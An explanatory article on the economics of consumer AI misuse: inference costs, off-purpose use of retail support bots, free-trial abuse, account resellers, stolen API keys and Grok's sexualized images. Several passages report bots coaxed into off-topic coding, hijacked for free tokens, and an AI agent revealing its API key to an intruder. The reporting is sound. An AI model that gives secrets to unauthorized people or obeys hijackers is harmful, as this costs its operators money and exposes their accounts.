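# The economics of abuse and misuse costs in consumer AI

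## Who pays when a consumer AI product is misused

Generative AI products write text, make pictures or produce computer code on request. Some, such as ChatGPT, are standalone products, while others are built into a shop's website to help customers with orders and refunds. The operator pays for the computing behind every answer, so misuse costs it money even when nobody gets hurt. When misuse does hurt people, the firm may or may not bear the cost of the injury. The economics of abuse and misuse covers how large both costs are, who ends up paying them, and whether the prospect of paying pushes firms to make safer products, make cheaper ones, or shift the loss to somebody else.

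### Why every answer costs money

Ordinary software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy. Once a company has built a photo-sharing site, one more user adds a little storage and network traffic, and a user who opens five free accounts adds hardly more. *The $100B question* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes two decades in which technology businesses relied on near-zero marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) and gross margins above 80%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

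The operator of a generative AI product has to run a model on expensive chips for every request. The model is a program containing billions of numbers set during training, the process that builds it. It produces its answer in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and the chips do a new round of calculation for each token. The ten-thousandth answer therefore takes as much computing as the first, and a long answer takes more than a short one. The cost of running the model to produce answers is called the inference cost. Training is expensive too, but an additional user raises only the inference cost.

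*Can AI companies become profitable?*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts one leading AI company's inference cost at about $4 billion against $6 billion of revenue. That is a gross margin of around 30%, compared with the 70–80% typical of other software businesses. Figures for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also suggest high computing costs. According to the research firm Sacra, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times a quarter earlier. That spending took about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, though some of it was for purposes other than answering customers. Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in 26% of its revenue over twelve months, or about $230 each, which leaves little to cover a user who keeps the model running all night.

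Falling prices only partly offset the cost of misuse. Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a very large model will cost over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but expects the computing for advanced reasoning to stay scarce. Consumption is also growing. In *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, Singh (2026), a regional head at the payments company Stripe, writes that AI agents can push usage far beyond what a business planned for. These programs carry out a task in many steps without a person typing each request. Singh adds that two users of the same product can create very different workloads, which pushes AI companies toward charging by use. Lovable, a service that creates software with AI, started with subscriptions and now bills by the token once a customer has used up the plan's free allowance. A firm that charges a flat fee, or nothing, has to cover the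 cost of the extra use itself.

### Deployers and model providers

The firm a consumer deals with is often not the firm that built the model. A deployer offers an AI product to consumers, whether or not it built the underlying model. A model provider builds the model and sells access to it. OpenAI does both, since it sells access to its models and runs ChatGPT. A clothing retailer with a help bot is only a deployer, and there may be another company between it and the model provider. Gap, for example, deployed a chatbot on its website using software from Sierra, a startup. The Information reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra apologized to Gap after someone got the chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

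Who pays for misuse depends on who is billed for the computing. If a retailer pays a model provider by the token and a visitor uses the retailer's help bot to do his homework, the retailer pays for those tokens and the provider earns revenue. If the same visitor abuses a free account on a model provider's own app, the provider pays for the computing. Responsibility for injuries is harder to assign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that this responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that existing liability law may not handle this well.

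### Off-purpose use, compute theft and harmful use

Off-purpose use is use of a product for tasks its deployer did not intend to pay for. The restaurant chain Chipotle lets customers order through a bot called Pepper. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers discovered Pepper would also answer programming questions and write code, and that one of them turned it into a free coding assistant that anyone could use. Chipotle quickly changed the product to stop this. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, told Gizmodo that it was less like hacking than like taking too many free samples at Costco. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, thought the misuse had no meaningful effect on Chipotle's costs.

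That may well be right for one prank, but it is less reassuring for a deployer that someone deliberately sets out to harm. CIO.com, a trade publication for technology managers, warned in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which an attacker floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests and the victim is billed for them.

Compute theft means getting paid model access without paying, through fake accounts, unpaid bills or stolen keys. In the common form, someone uses up a free trial and opens another under a new name. Singh writes that Stripe found more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies have links to abuse of multiple accounts. That figure calls for some caution because Stripe sells tools for catching such abuse, and a sixth of sign-ups may not use a sixth of the computing. Thieves also take the keys that let programs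 run on a paying customer's account. Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 call this token jacking and treat it as a new version of an old way of stealing computing power. The customer whose key was stolen gets the first bill and will presumably ask the provider to cancel it.

Chipotle offered Pepper, its chatbot, for free and attracted users it didn't want, while someone who abuses a free trial takes the product the firm is trying to sell. In both cases, the firm loses money immediately and can find the loss in its own computing bill.

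Harmful use injures the user or someone else, whatever it costs in computing. According to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), once the image editor of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was built into the social network X, anyone there could take an everyday picture another user had posted, have Grok sexualize it, and spread the result without leaving the site. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that X users asked for such images underneath a photo she had posted, and that Grok posted them in reply, including versions without her hijab. No court has ruled on the allegations.

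A stolen token adds to a firm's computing bill that same month, but a claim for an injury may take most of a year to reach a court. Al-Khatahtbeh says she found the images on about January 2, 2026 and reported them to Grok and X at around the same time. She went to the police a day or so later and filed suit on November 18, more than ten months after finding the images. Five days after she sued, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A victim who never finds the image, or cannot afford a lawyer, never brings a claim. Until a victim sues, the firm's accounts show a subscriber who makes such pictures as just another active subscriber.

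The categories can overlap. Someone who runs a scam from a stolen account is stealing computing power and using it to do harm, and the firm tends to notice the theft first.

### The deployer's costs in one line

Misuse costs the deployer the following sum:

*wasted inference + unpaid bills + testing and safeguards + customers lost to false positives + (share borne × total harm)*

Wasted inference is computing used for off-purpose requests. Unpaid bills cover computing that the firm meant to charge for but couldn't, so each token falls under only one of these headings. Testing includes red-teaming, which is paying people or running programs to attack a product and find its failures before others do. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, such as a filter, a usage cap or an age check.

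Safeguards sometimes produce false positives, wrongly blocking legitimate users or requests, and some of the affected users will leave. According to CIO.com's article on support bots, every way of locking the bots down has drawbacks, and a deployer can end up undermining the business case for having a bot at all. User complaints can also lead companies to weaken safeguards. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, rolled back stronger guardrails after users complained. If the allegation is true, the company acted on complaints from people making images without hearing from the people depicted in them.

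The last item in the sum has two parts, total harm and the share borne. Total harm includes all the losses, financial or otherwise, that misuse causes to anyone. The share borne is the fraction of that harm that the deployer pays for through damages, fines or lost customers after a scandal. Neither is easy to measure. Bengio and colleagues write that harms such as scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

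### Harm to people who are not customers

Economists call harm an external cost when it falls on people other than the firm whose choices affect it. A fabricated intimate image is a clear example. The customer gets the image he asked for, and the firm gets a subscription fee or at least an active user. The woman in the picture may have no account with the firm and may never have agreed to its terms. If so, she can't respond by cancelling, as a customer who gets bad answers can. The plaintiffs in the class action that SC Media describes are people in her position, some of them minors, who allege that others made sexual abuse images from their photographs.

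Bengio and colleagues cite intimate imagery as an example of a market failure, because the cost of developing the product excludes part of its cost to society. They add that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They judge that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the share borne. Suppose that misuse of an image tool does $1 million of harm a year, and that a filter costing $100,000 would prevent half of it. For everyone taken together the filter is a bargain, because it avoids $500,000 of harm for a fifth of that sum. A deployer that bears 5% of the harm sees it differently. The filter saves that firm $25,000 and costs it $100,000. On money alone, the firm will buy the filter only if

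*share borne × harm prevented > cost of the safeguard*

which in this case means a share above 20%. If the filter also drives away legitimate customers worth $50,000 a year, the share has to be above 30%.

Firms need no outside pressure to prevent compute theft, because the losses are their own. A firm that spends $100,000 to prevent $500,000 of losses from trial abuse comes out $400,000 ahead. One would therefore expect firms to act quickly and thoroughly against freeloaders and more slowly on injuries to strangers, even if the people who run them are decent. Conscience, public anger and fear of regulators can all change the result despite the financial incentive.

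### When a response counts as safer design

Firms can respond to any part of the cost of misuse, and many of their responses have nothing to do with safety. A response counts as safer design if it reduces harm, but not if it only lowers the firm's costs or shifts the loss to another party, even if doing so makes business sense.

Limiting the length of a support bot's answers saves tokens but does not reduce harm. Blocking an image editor from undressing people in photographs improves safety, if the block works, because there are fewer victims. Some measures both save money and reduce harm. For example, a firm may start checking identities at sign-up to stop trial abuse, and the check may also keep out people it has already banned for harassment. Only keeping out the banned users counts toward safety, although the savings from reduced trial abuse may have paid for the check.

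A company can try to move the loss from misuse to users by suing them. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. It was the first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), and xAI brought it while facing suits that argue xAI is responsible. A win would put the cost on the user. It would reduce harm only if it deterred other users, and a civil claim probably won't deter someone who is already willing to risk prison.

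Harm can shift, as losses can, when users move to a less restrictive product. The class-action plaintiffs allege that a man who made abuse images of one of them chose Grok because it was less restrictive. A firm that tightens its product and sends such a user to a laxer competitor reduces its own exposure, but there may be just as many victims. A fall in one firm's abuse reports is therefore weak evidence of safer design unless there is also evidence of where the users went.

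## What off-purpose conversations add to the inference bill

In March 2026 people began posting screenshots of retailers' support bots writing code. A March 6 post on X recommended Amazon's customer support as a way to use Claude for free. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), a trade report, identifies the bot as Rufus, the shopping assistant Amazon launched in 2024, and says Amazon had not restricted it further by March 24. In the examples people shared, the bot wrote code for the Fibonacci sequence or gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com tested Amazon's bot and got similar behavior, it reported on April 9 in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*.

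Accounts conflict on whether Pepper, Chipotle's ordering bot, could write code. The best-known claim that it could was a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, whose company, Docket, sells tools for testing such bots. CX Foundation wrote in March that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. In April a Chipotle spokeswoman told CIO.com that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use. Gizmodo later reported on a coding tool that ran on Pepper until Chipotle blocked its access. According to that report, Pepper dates from 2020 and uses Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPSoft.

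The bot could still have been able to write code even if the screenshot was faked. The spokeswoman's broader statement is harder to reconcile with Gizmodo's account, because a bot that couldn't code would have been useless inside a coding tool, and Chipotle would have had little reason to shut anyone out. Gizmodo also interviewed one of the developers. The evidence for the Amazon case is still stronger, because journalists reproduced it themselves.

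Off-topic conversations do not always cost much. The Information found that the website bot of Glean, an AI search startup, would advise on how much vodka to buy for a party of 20 (two to three bottles), and that the bot of AutoRabit, which makes tools for software developers, would answer a question about magic mushrooms. Such replies may embarrass a company, but they can be as short as an answer about store hours, while code takes many more tokens.

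### The off-purpose share of spending

In a rough estimate for CIO.com, Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, said that a customer's question about an order or opening hours uses perhaps 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for a small programming task easily uses more than 2,000. Kale rounds this to a tenfold difference in cost.

Let *f* be the fraction of conversations that are off-purpose, and let *k* be the cost of an off-purpose conversation divided by the cost of an ordinary one. If an ordinary conversation costs one unit, the average conversation costs *fk* for the off-purpose part plus 1 − *f* for the ordinary part. The share of spending that goes to off-purpose use is therefore

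*fk / (fk + 1 − f)*

If 5% of conversations are off-purpose (*f*) and each costs 10 times as much as a real customer's conversation (*k*), they account for 0.5 / 1.45, or 34%, of the inference bill. The bill is 53% higher than what the shop would pay to serve only its real customers.

| Off-purpose share of conversations | Share of spending if *k* = 4 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
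| 5% | 17% | 24% | 34% |
| 8% | 26% | 34% | 47% |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO.com that if 5–8% of a bot's traffic is off-purpose or unusually complex, it can take a quarter or more of the spending on inference. For that to be true, these conversations must cost at least roughly four times as much as ordinary ones if they make up 8% of traffic, or six times as much if they make up 5%. Kale and Gogia both assume the percentage, and neither cites a count of real conversations. If the true figure is 1%, off-purpose conversations take about 9% of the spending, even with Kale's tenfold cost multiple.

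### From shares to dollars

Model providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens usually cost several times as much. Suppose a shop's bot handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 5,000 are off-purpose. If an ordinary conversation produces 250 output tokens and an off-purpose one produces 2,500, the off-purpose conversations produce 12.5 million output tokens, about a third of the total. The shop's whole bill is small, so the off-purpose conversations still add only a small amount.

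Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, and a shop probably wouldn't need it to track parcels. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $10 for output. Google Cloud charges an introductory price of $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash until December 31, 2026. For the cheapest models, programmer Simon Willison's price log, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026), records $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and for its rivals from OpenAI and Meta.

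| Model | Output price per million tokens | Ordinary conversations | Off-purpose conversations | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $950 | $500 | $1,450 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $238 | $125 | $363 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $3.75 | $89 | $47 | $136 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $12 | $6 | $18 |

Off-purpose conversations make up 34% of the bill in every row, but their monthly cost ranges from $500 down to the price of a sandwich. The $47 for Gemini 3.8 Flash will rise to $94 when Google's introductory price ends. These costs scale with traffic, so a retailer with 10 million conversations a month would spend $50,000 on off-purpose use with Fable 5.2, or about $4,700 with Gemini 3.8 Flash at the introductory price.

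Input also costs money. Before a support bot can answer, the model has to read its standing instructions, some of the shop's documents and the customer's message. Wild & Free Tools' *Customer Support Chatbot LLM Cost* (2026) gives a total of 1,280 tokens for the opening question, though this is one website's example, not a measurement. At Fable 5.2's input price, reading 1,280 tokens costs about one cent, as much as writing an ordinary 250-token answer. Over the month, input adds $1,024 to the shop's bill.

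Only $51 of that comes from off-purpose conversations, because the model processes the same instructions whether the visitor wants a refund or a computer program. The cost multiple therefore drops from 10 to a little over 5, and the off-purpose share of the bill drops from 34% to 22%. Estimates based only on answer length overstate that share, at least for short exchanges.

Long conversations push the off-purpose share of spending back up, because the model normally has to read the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message. Google Cloud says that its live voice and video service charges again for past turns at every new turn. In the example from Wild & Free Tools, input grows from 1,280 tokens on the first turn to 3,480 on the fifth, for a total of 11,900. If each off-purpose visitor spread the 2,500 tokens of output over five such turns, the input would cost nearly as much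 as the output. The shop's monthly loss on Fable 5.2 would then be about $976, and the off-purpose share of spending would return to about a third.

### When the visitor is a coding agent

A coding agent can use far more tokens than a person typing questions into a chat window, because at each step it rereads the code it has collected and the record of what it has done so far, then adds to both. If every step adds 10,000 tokens, the agent will have read a total of about 5 million after 31 steps.

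At $8 per million, a session's 5 million input tokens cost $40, as much as 400 of the off-purpose answers in the shop's bill. Thirteen such sessions would cost more than the month's 5,000 answers combined. Connecting a support bot to a coding tool, as the developers did with Pepper, is therefore a bigger financial threat than a customer asking for a few lines of code out of curiosity.

The deployer pays the full $40 only if every token the model reads is charged at the ordinary price. Providers can store the results of reading a text and reuse them when the same text is sent again, and they charge much less for this cached input. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. If all 5 million tokens came from the cache, reading them would cost $1. In practice some text is always new, and storing it costs extra. *Claude Model Pricing*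 (2026), Anthropic's price list of August 31, lists the cheaper storage option at 25% more than ordinary input.

Willison published the figures for one of his sessions in June 2026, on an earlier version of Fable. The session used 55.9 million tokens and cost $74. Across all his work that day, caching saved him about $517, reducing his bill to about $83. A deployer whose bot does not cache well could pay closer to the full $600 for the same usage.

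A support bot is poorly suited to work like this if it accepts only short messages or forgets earlier ones. But because such use is possible, the average loss is a poor predictor of the loss in the worst month. Willison says he hesitates to put his own AI applications online because he fears a large bill, and he has become more hesitant since learning that resellers of cheap model access route requests through unprotected support bots.

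### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

The price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* announced a model with what the company called near-frontier performance, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Haiku 4.5 still cost that much at the end of August 2026, but Haiku 5.5, released that autumn, costs a tenth as much for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its more expensive Fable line from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price that month.

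Prices have fallen partly because providers learn to run models more efficiently. According to Willison, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, and credited a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding improvements that lowered its serving costs by 20%. That saving is too small to explain the whole price cut, and competition probably explains much of the rest. By November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all charged the same $0.10 and $0.50 for their smallest current models. Smaller models also keep improving, so a deployer can get last year's quality from a cheaper model.

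Some prices rise. On December 1, Google Cloud ended a half-price promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, doubling their output price to $20. A new model may also divide text into smaller tokens, so that the same price per token buys less text. Willison found that the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came to 42% more tokens on Claude Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6.

Meanwhile, tasks have come to use more tokens. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output even when the user never sees it. Agents also use tokens on the repeated reading described above. Fortune (2026) reports a Gartner estimate that an agent can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange.

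The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls to a tenth and the task needs 5 times as many tokens, the cost halves. If it needs 30 times as many, the cost triples. Willison tests every new model by asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, but at the highest reasoning setting its drawing cost 89 cents, against 63 cents for the older model. At a lower setting, the newer model's drawing cost 12 cents and the older model's cost 18.

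The cost of off-purpose use should shrink if a shop keeps a simple question-and-answer bot and moves it to newer, cheaper models. If the shop instead uses the savings to turn the bot into an agent that can investigate a missing order over many steps, off-purpose users also get a product that can run for much longer at the shop's expense.

### Do freeloaders threaten the budget?

Kale thinks that freeloaders making up 5% of traffic could blow a "material hole" in a company's AI budget that nobody could explain at the quarterly review. Gogia expects the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Both told CIO.com that the losses are hard to see because accounting systems record off-purpose sessions as ordinary customer conversations. Gogia adds that the costs rise too gradually to set off an alert, and that few companies track what their tokens were used for.

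Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that support bots receive many off-purpose requests. He points out that a person who wants free coding help can open a free ChatGPT account, and that a shop's bot is probably the worst tool for the job. Kale replies that free accounts soon hit their limits on complex questions, while support bots often have no usage limit and run more capable models.

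Kale's reply has some merit. Rob Dezendorf, who connected Pepper to a coding tool, told Gizmodo that the project started as a joke but caught on because people want far more computing than they can afford. The project had 824 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub when Gizmodo wrote about it, but stars don't show that anyone used Pepper for real work. Free products also aren't necessarily weak. Willison notes that Google gives its free users Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which costs developers twice as much per token as Gemini 3.8 Flash does at its introductory rate. St-Maurice is probably right about casual users, but someone looking for a large supply of free tokens has more reason to go after an unprotected bot.

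Gartner analyst Nader Henein also doubts that off-purpose use will be very expensive, but for a different reason. He told CIO.com that most large organizations either pay for an unlimited plan or run their models themselves. Under an unlimited plan, the vendor bears the cost of extra tokens until the contract comes up for renewal. A company with its own chips has already paid for them and loses money only if the extra traffic forces it to buy more or slows down service for real customers.

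Other shops pay by the conversation. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), from the support-bot vendor eesel, advertises 500 tickets or chats a month for $299, including the cost of the model. That is about 60 cents a chat however long the answers are, so the vendor makes money on short chats and risks losing it on long ones. The shop no longer has to care how many tokens a freeloader uses, but it pays 60 cents for each freeloader's chat, while the tokens in the earlier example cost about 11 cents even on Fable 5.2. Larger customers may well get a better rate.

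Fortune cites a survey by WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. But such overruns can happen without off-purpose use. According to Willison, Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months as coding agents caught on, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. That limit, for one employee and one tool, is three times what the example shop loses to off-purpose answers on Fable 5.2.

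On these numbers, Henein and St-Maurice have the stronger argument about an ordinary retailer, while Kale and Gogia have the stronger argument about a very busy bot on an expensive model or one that outsiders have connected to an agent. The example shop loses $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Willison gives the median pay of an Uber software engineer as $330,000 a year, so the loss would cover slightly less than one week of that engineer's time. If topic limits and token caps took longer than that to build and maintain, the saved tokens alone would not cover their cost in the first year.

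The shop could save more by changing models than by blocking off-purpose conversations. Moving from Fable 5.2 to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the introductory price would cut its monthly spending on output by $1,314, compared with $500 for blocking every off-purpose conversation and keeping Fable 5.2. The cheaper model might still answer anything a visitor asks. St-Maurice, who doubts there is a budget problem, takes that risk more seriously than the token bill. He told CIO.com that an attacker who gets free code out of a bot may wonder what else it can be made to do.

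## Free-trial abuse, resold accounts and stolen keys

Google researchers describe a range of ways to take computing that somebody else pays for, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). At the low end, people get a shop's support bot to write code. At the high end, thieves get into a company's account with a model provider, where charges can pass $100,000 in a day. Free-trial abuse falls in between, since each fake account costs the provider little but one person can open many.

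### How a free trial becomes money

AI firms give new users free computing, hoping that some will become paying customers. Emily Glassberg Sands, head of data and AI at Stripe, said in Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands* that free trials and credits have taken over much of the role of paid advertising.

A thief who wants to make money from free trials first needs many identities. Programs fill in the sign-up forms with throwaway email addresses. If the firm asks for a card, the thief can use a virtual card, a temporary number that may expire within a day. Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to join one AI video service from 251 internet addresses. Kirk, an Okta director, writes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) that this took one month. Okta's technical post gives dates three years apart, probably because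 of a misprint.

Each account then gets whatever the firm gives new customers. In July 2026 Amazon's cloud service, which also runs Anthropic's Claude models, offered them $100 of credit and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Credits for startups are much larger, up to $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google.

The thief can spend the credit on his own projects or sell it. A reseller called Poison Claude says it pools accounts with unspent bonus credit. Its customers pay in cryptocurrency and receive a key that their programs send with each request. Poison Claude forwards the request through one of the pooled accounts and sends back the answer. When the credit in one account runs out, the reseller can switch to another without anyone paying the provider.

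Poison Claude advertises prices at 5–15% of the official rate. A $100 credit therefore sells for $5 to $15, and the reseller profits only if opening an account costs less than that. A sign-up check that added $15 to the cost of each fake account would eliminate the profit, even if the reseller could still get past it.

Okta found 872 active users on Poison Claude, whose operators had exposed the number by mistake. Other resellers are far bigger. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", many of them advertised on Chinese-language marketplaces, that can send tens of millions of requests a day. People in China often can't buy access to the leading American models directly, so lower official prices would not end the demand. Buyers also take risks, since a reseller can read everything they send and may give them a weaker model than the one it advertised.

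### Counting the abusers

Most of the figures on trial abuse come from Stripe, which also sells Radar, a tool for detecting it. When Shipper asked how an AI company should protect itself, Sands began by recommending Radar's most expensive plan.

Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026. The count covers every industry Stripe serves, although they attribute much of the rise to AI companies. Better detection would also have raised the count. Sands has given lower figures. She told Shipper that trial abuse had quadrupled in six months, while Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft*, quotes her as saying that it had more than doubled. Abuse was evidently rising, but these figures don't show how fast.

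Lin and Wang also report that in two months Radar blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four AI businesses, saving an estimated $4.4 million in computing, or about $8 per trial. The estimate leaves out any revenue lost by turning away real customers. Stripe's *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle*, a sales page, gives Radar's precision as 95%, meaning 5% of the trials it blocks are legitimate. At that rate, about 27,500 of the 550,000 blocked trials would have been legitimate.

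A cost of $8 per account can still add up when the same people open many accounts. Stripe's *How AI changes the fight against fraud* describes a coordinated attack that used multiple accounts to systematically collect free tokens. At that rate, 10,000 such accounts would cost a company $80,000.

Stripe has published two very different figures for the share of sign-ups that are abusive. Sands told Shipper that multi-account abusers make up about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies, and Endigest, a site that summarizes engineering blogs, reports 7.4% from a Stripe post. By May 2026 Stripe put the share at more than one in six, or about 17%, which is the figure Singh used.

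The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 7.4% refers to people suspected of opening several accounts to get free computing. When Stripe announced the higher figure, its definition also included people who spread stolen-card activity over several accounts to avoid detection. On its sales page, Stripe says one in six registrations come from "bad actors already known to Stripe", who may have done something different at another company. In Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*, the figure is one in six *attempted* sign-ups, which would include those Radar stopped.

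The change from 7% to 17% is not good evidence that abuse more than doubled within a few months, because the difference between attempted and completed sign-ups could account for nearly the whole gap. If 17 of every 100 attempts are abusive and filters stop 10 of those, 7 abusive accounts remain among 90 completed sign-ups, or just under 8%. Real growth may also have played a part, since Sands told Roberts that abuse had accelerated sharply in the previous month.

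Neither figure measures the share of people who cheat, because someone who opens 1,000 accounts is counted 1,000 times. Stripe's description of trial abuse also covers people who never intend to pay and cancel as soon as they get access. A firm can't tell them apart from customers who cancel on the first day for fear of forgetting later.

### What it costs to win a paying customer

Sands gave Shipper the example of a large AI company that spent $25 on model use for each free trial. Only 4% of the trials led to a paid subscription. The company's cost of winning a customer was

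*cost per trial / conversion rate = $25 / 0.04 = $625*

A subscriber paying $20 a month would take more than two and a half years to cover that, even if serving him cost nothing.

In another example Roberts reports, an unnamed Stripe client raised its conversion rate from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 by blocking fraudulent accounts. At $25 a trial, a rate of 1 in 3 lowers the cost of a paying customer to $75. One in 25 is 4%, so Sands may have been describing the same company both times. Neither article confirms this, and Fortune later clarified that the improved rate applied to only one startup. The fall from $625 to $75 therefore combines two anecdotes and may never have happened at any single firm.

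The two rates imply a great deal of abuse. Without the filter, 4 of every 100 trials lead to payment. If those 4 are a third of the trials left after filtering, then 12 trials remain and the filter must have blocked 88. That fits Sands's statement that the vast majority of the users she examined at the company with $25 trial costs were abusers. With the filter, a company in this position would spend $300 on trials instead of $2,500 and win the same four customers.

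A filter can also reach a conversion rate of one in three while turning away real customers. If it blocks 91 trials, including one from someone who would have paid, 3 of the remaining 9 users pay. The conversion rate and the $75 cost per customer are again the same, but the company has lost a quarter of its new paying customers. It can detect the loss only by comparing the number of paying customers before and after it adds the filter.

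Sands says that some companies responded to abuse by blocking all virtual cards, which make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies. Others stopped offering trials. Neither step would stop a customer who signs up with an ordinary card, uses computing on credit and doesn't pay the invoice. Such a customer can use tens of thousands of dollars of computing, sometimes within an hour, before the payment fails.

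### Stolen keys

A thief who abuses a free trial gets only what the firm gives away, but one with a stolen key can run up charges on a paying customer's account. Google and others call this kind of token jacking LLMjacking, after the large language models behind most chatbots.

Many keys leak when programmers leave them in public code on GitHub. Others come from infected computers. Kirk analyzed one batch of stolen data from 5,871 machines and found dozens of working keys, along with thousands of tokens that would let a thief into an account without a password. METR, an organization that tests AI models, lost a key after one of its researchers ran AI agents on a server that was accidentally open to the internet. An intruder asked an agent for the key, and the agent revealed it (METR, 2026).

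Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. According to figures from the report quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the thieves. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) describes a reseller that charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use while shifting almost $1 million of model costs to one company.

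If such a reseller had a hypothetical 1,000 customers, it would take in $60,000 a month. If those customers ran up the whole $1 million in that month, each would receive about $1,000 of computing for $60. The reseller can afford to promise unlimited use because the victim pays for the computing.

The charges build up too fast for a monthly bill to serve as a warning. Sugue reports one case of more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never turned on any AI services and the intruders did it themselves, so even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large AI bill.

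### Who ends up with the bill

The owner of a stolen key owes the charges unless the provider agrees to cancel them. Unit 42 writes that victims have "very little recourse" and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes a team of three developers in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month with Google until a thief ran up about $82,000 on their account in two days. According to Tom's Hardware, a Google representative indicated that the charges would probably stand, citing the company's shared responsibility model, under which customers must protect their own accounts.

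Providers sometimes refund charges made with stolen keys after first refusing. Rod Danan, who runs the job-placement company Prentus, had never paid Google more than $50 a month. In March 2026 thieves used his API key to charge $10,138 to his account within minutes, almost all of it for generating video and images. Danan had made the key public because Google's instructions for its Maps service told customers to do so. Google later allowed Maps keys to run its Gemini models too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* that Google at first refused Danan a refund, then reimbursed him and another customer after the article appeared.

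Most victims get no press coverage. A post on Google's developer forum, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, describes a company that had been disputing its bill for two months.

A spending cap limits the loss, no matter who pays for it. Google began letting developers set monthly caps on Gemini projects on March 16, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). But one customer told Johnson that a $250 cap had failed to stop a higher bill. Google can raise such limits to $100,000 without asking the customer once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. After the refunds, the company said it would keep the policy.

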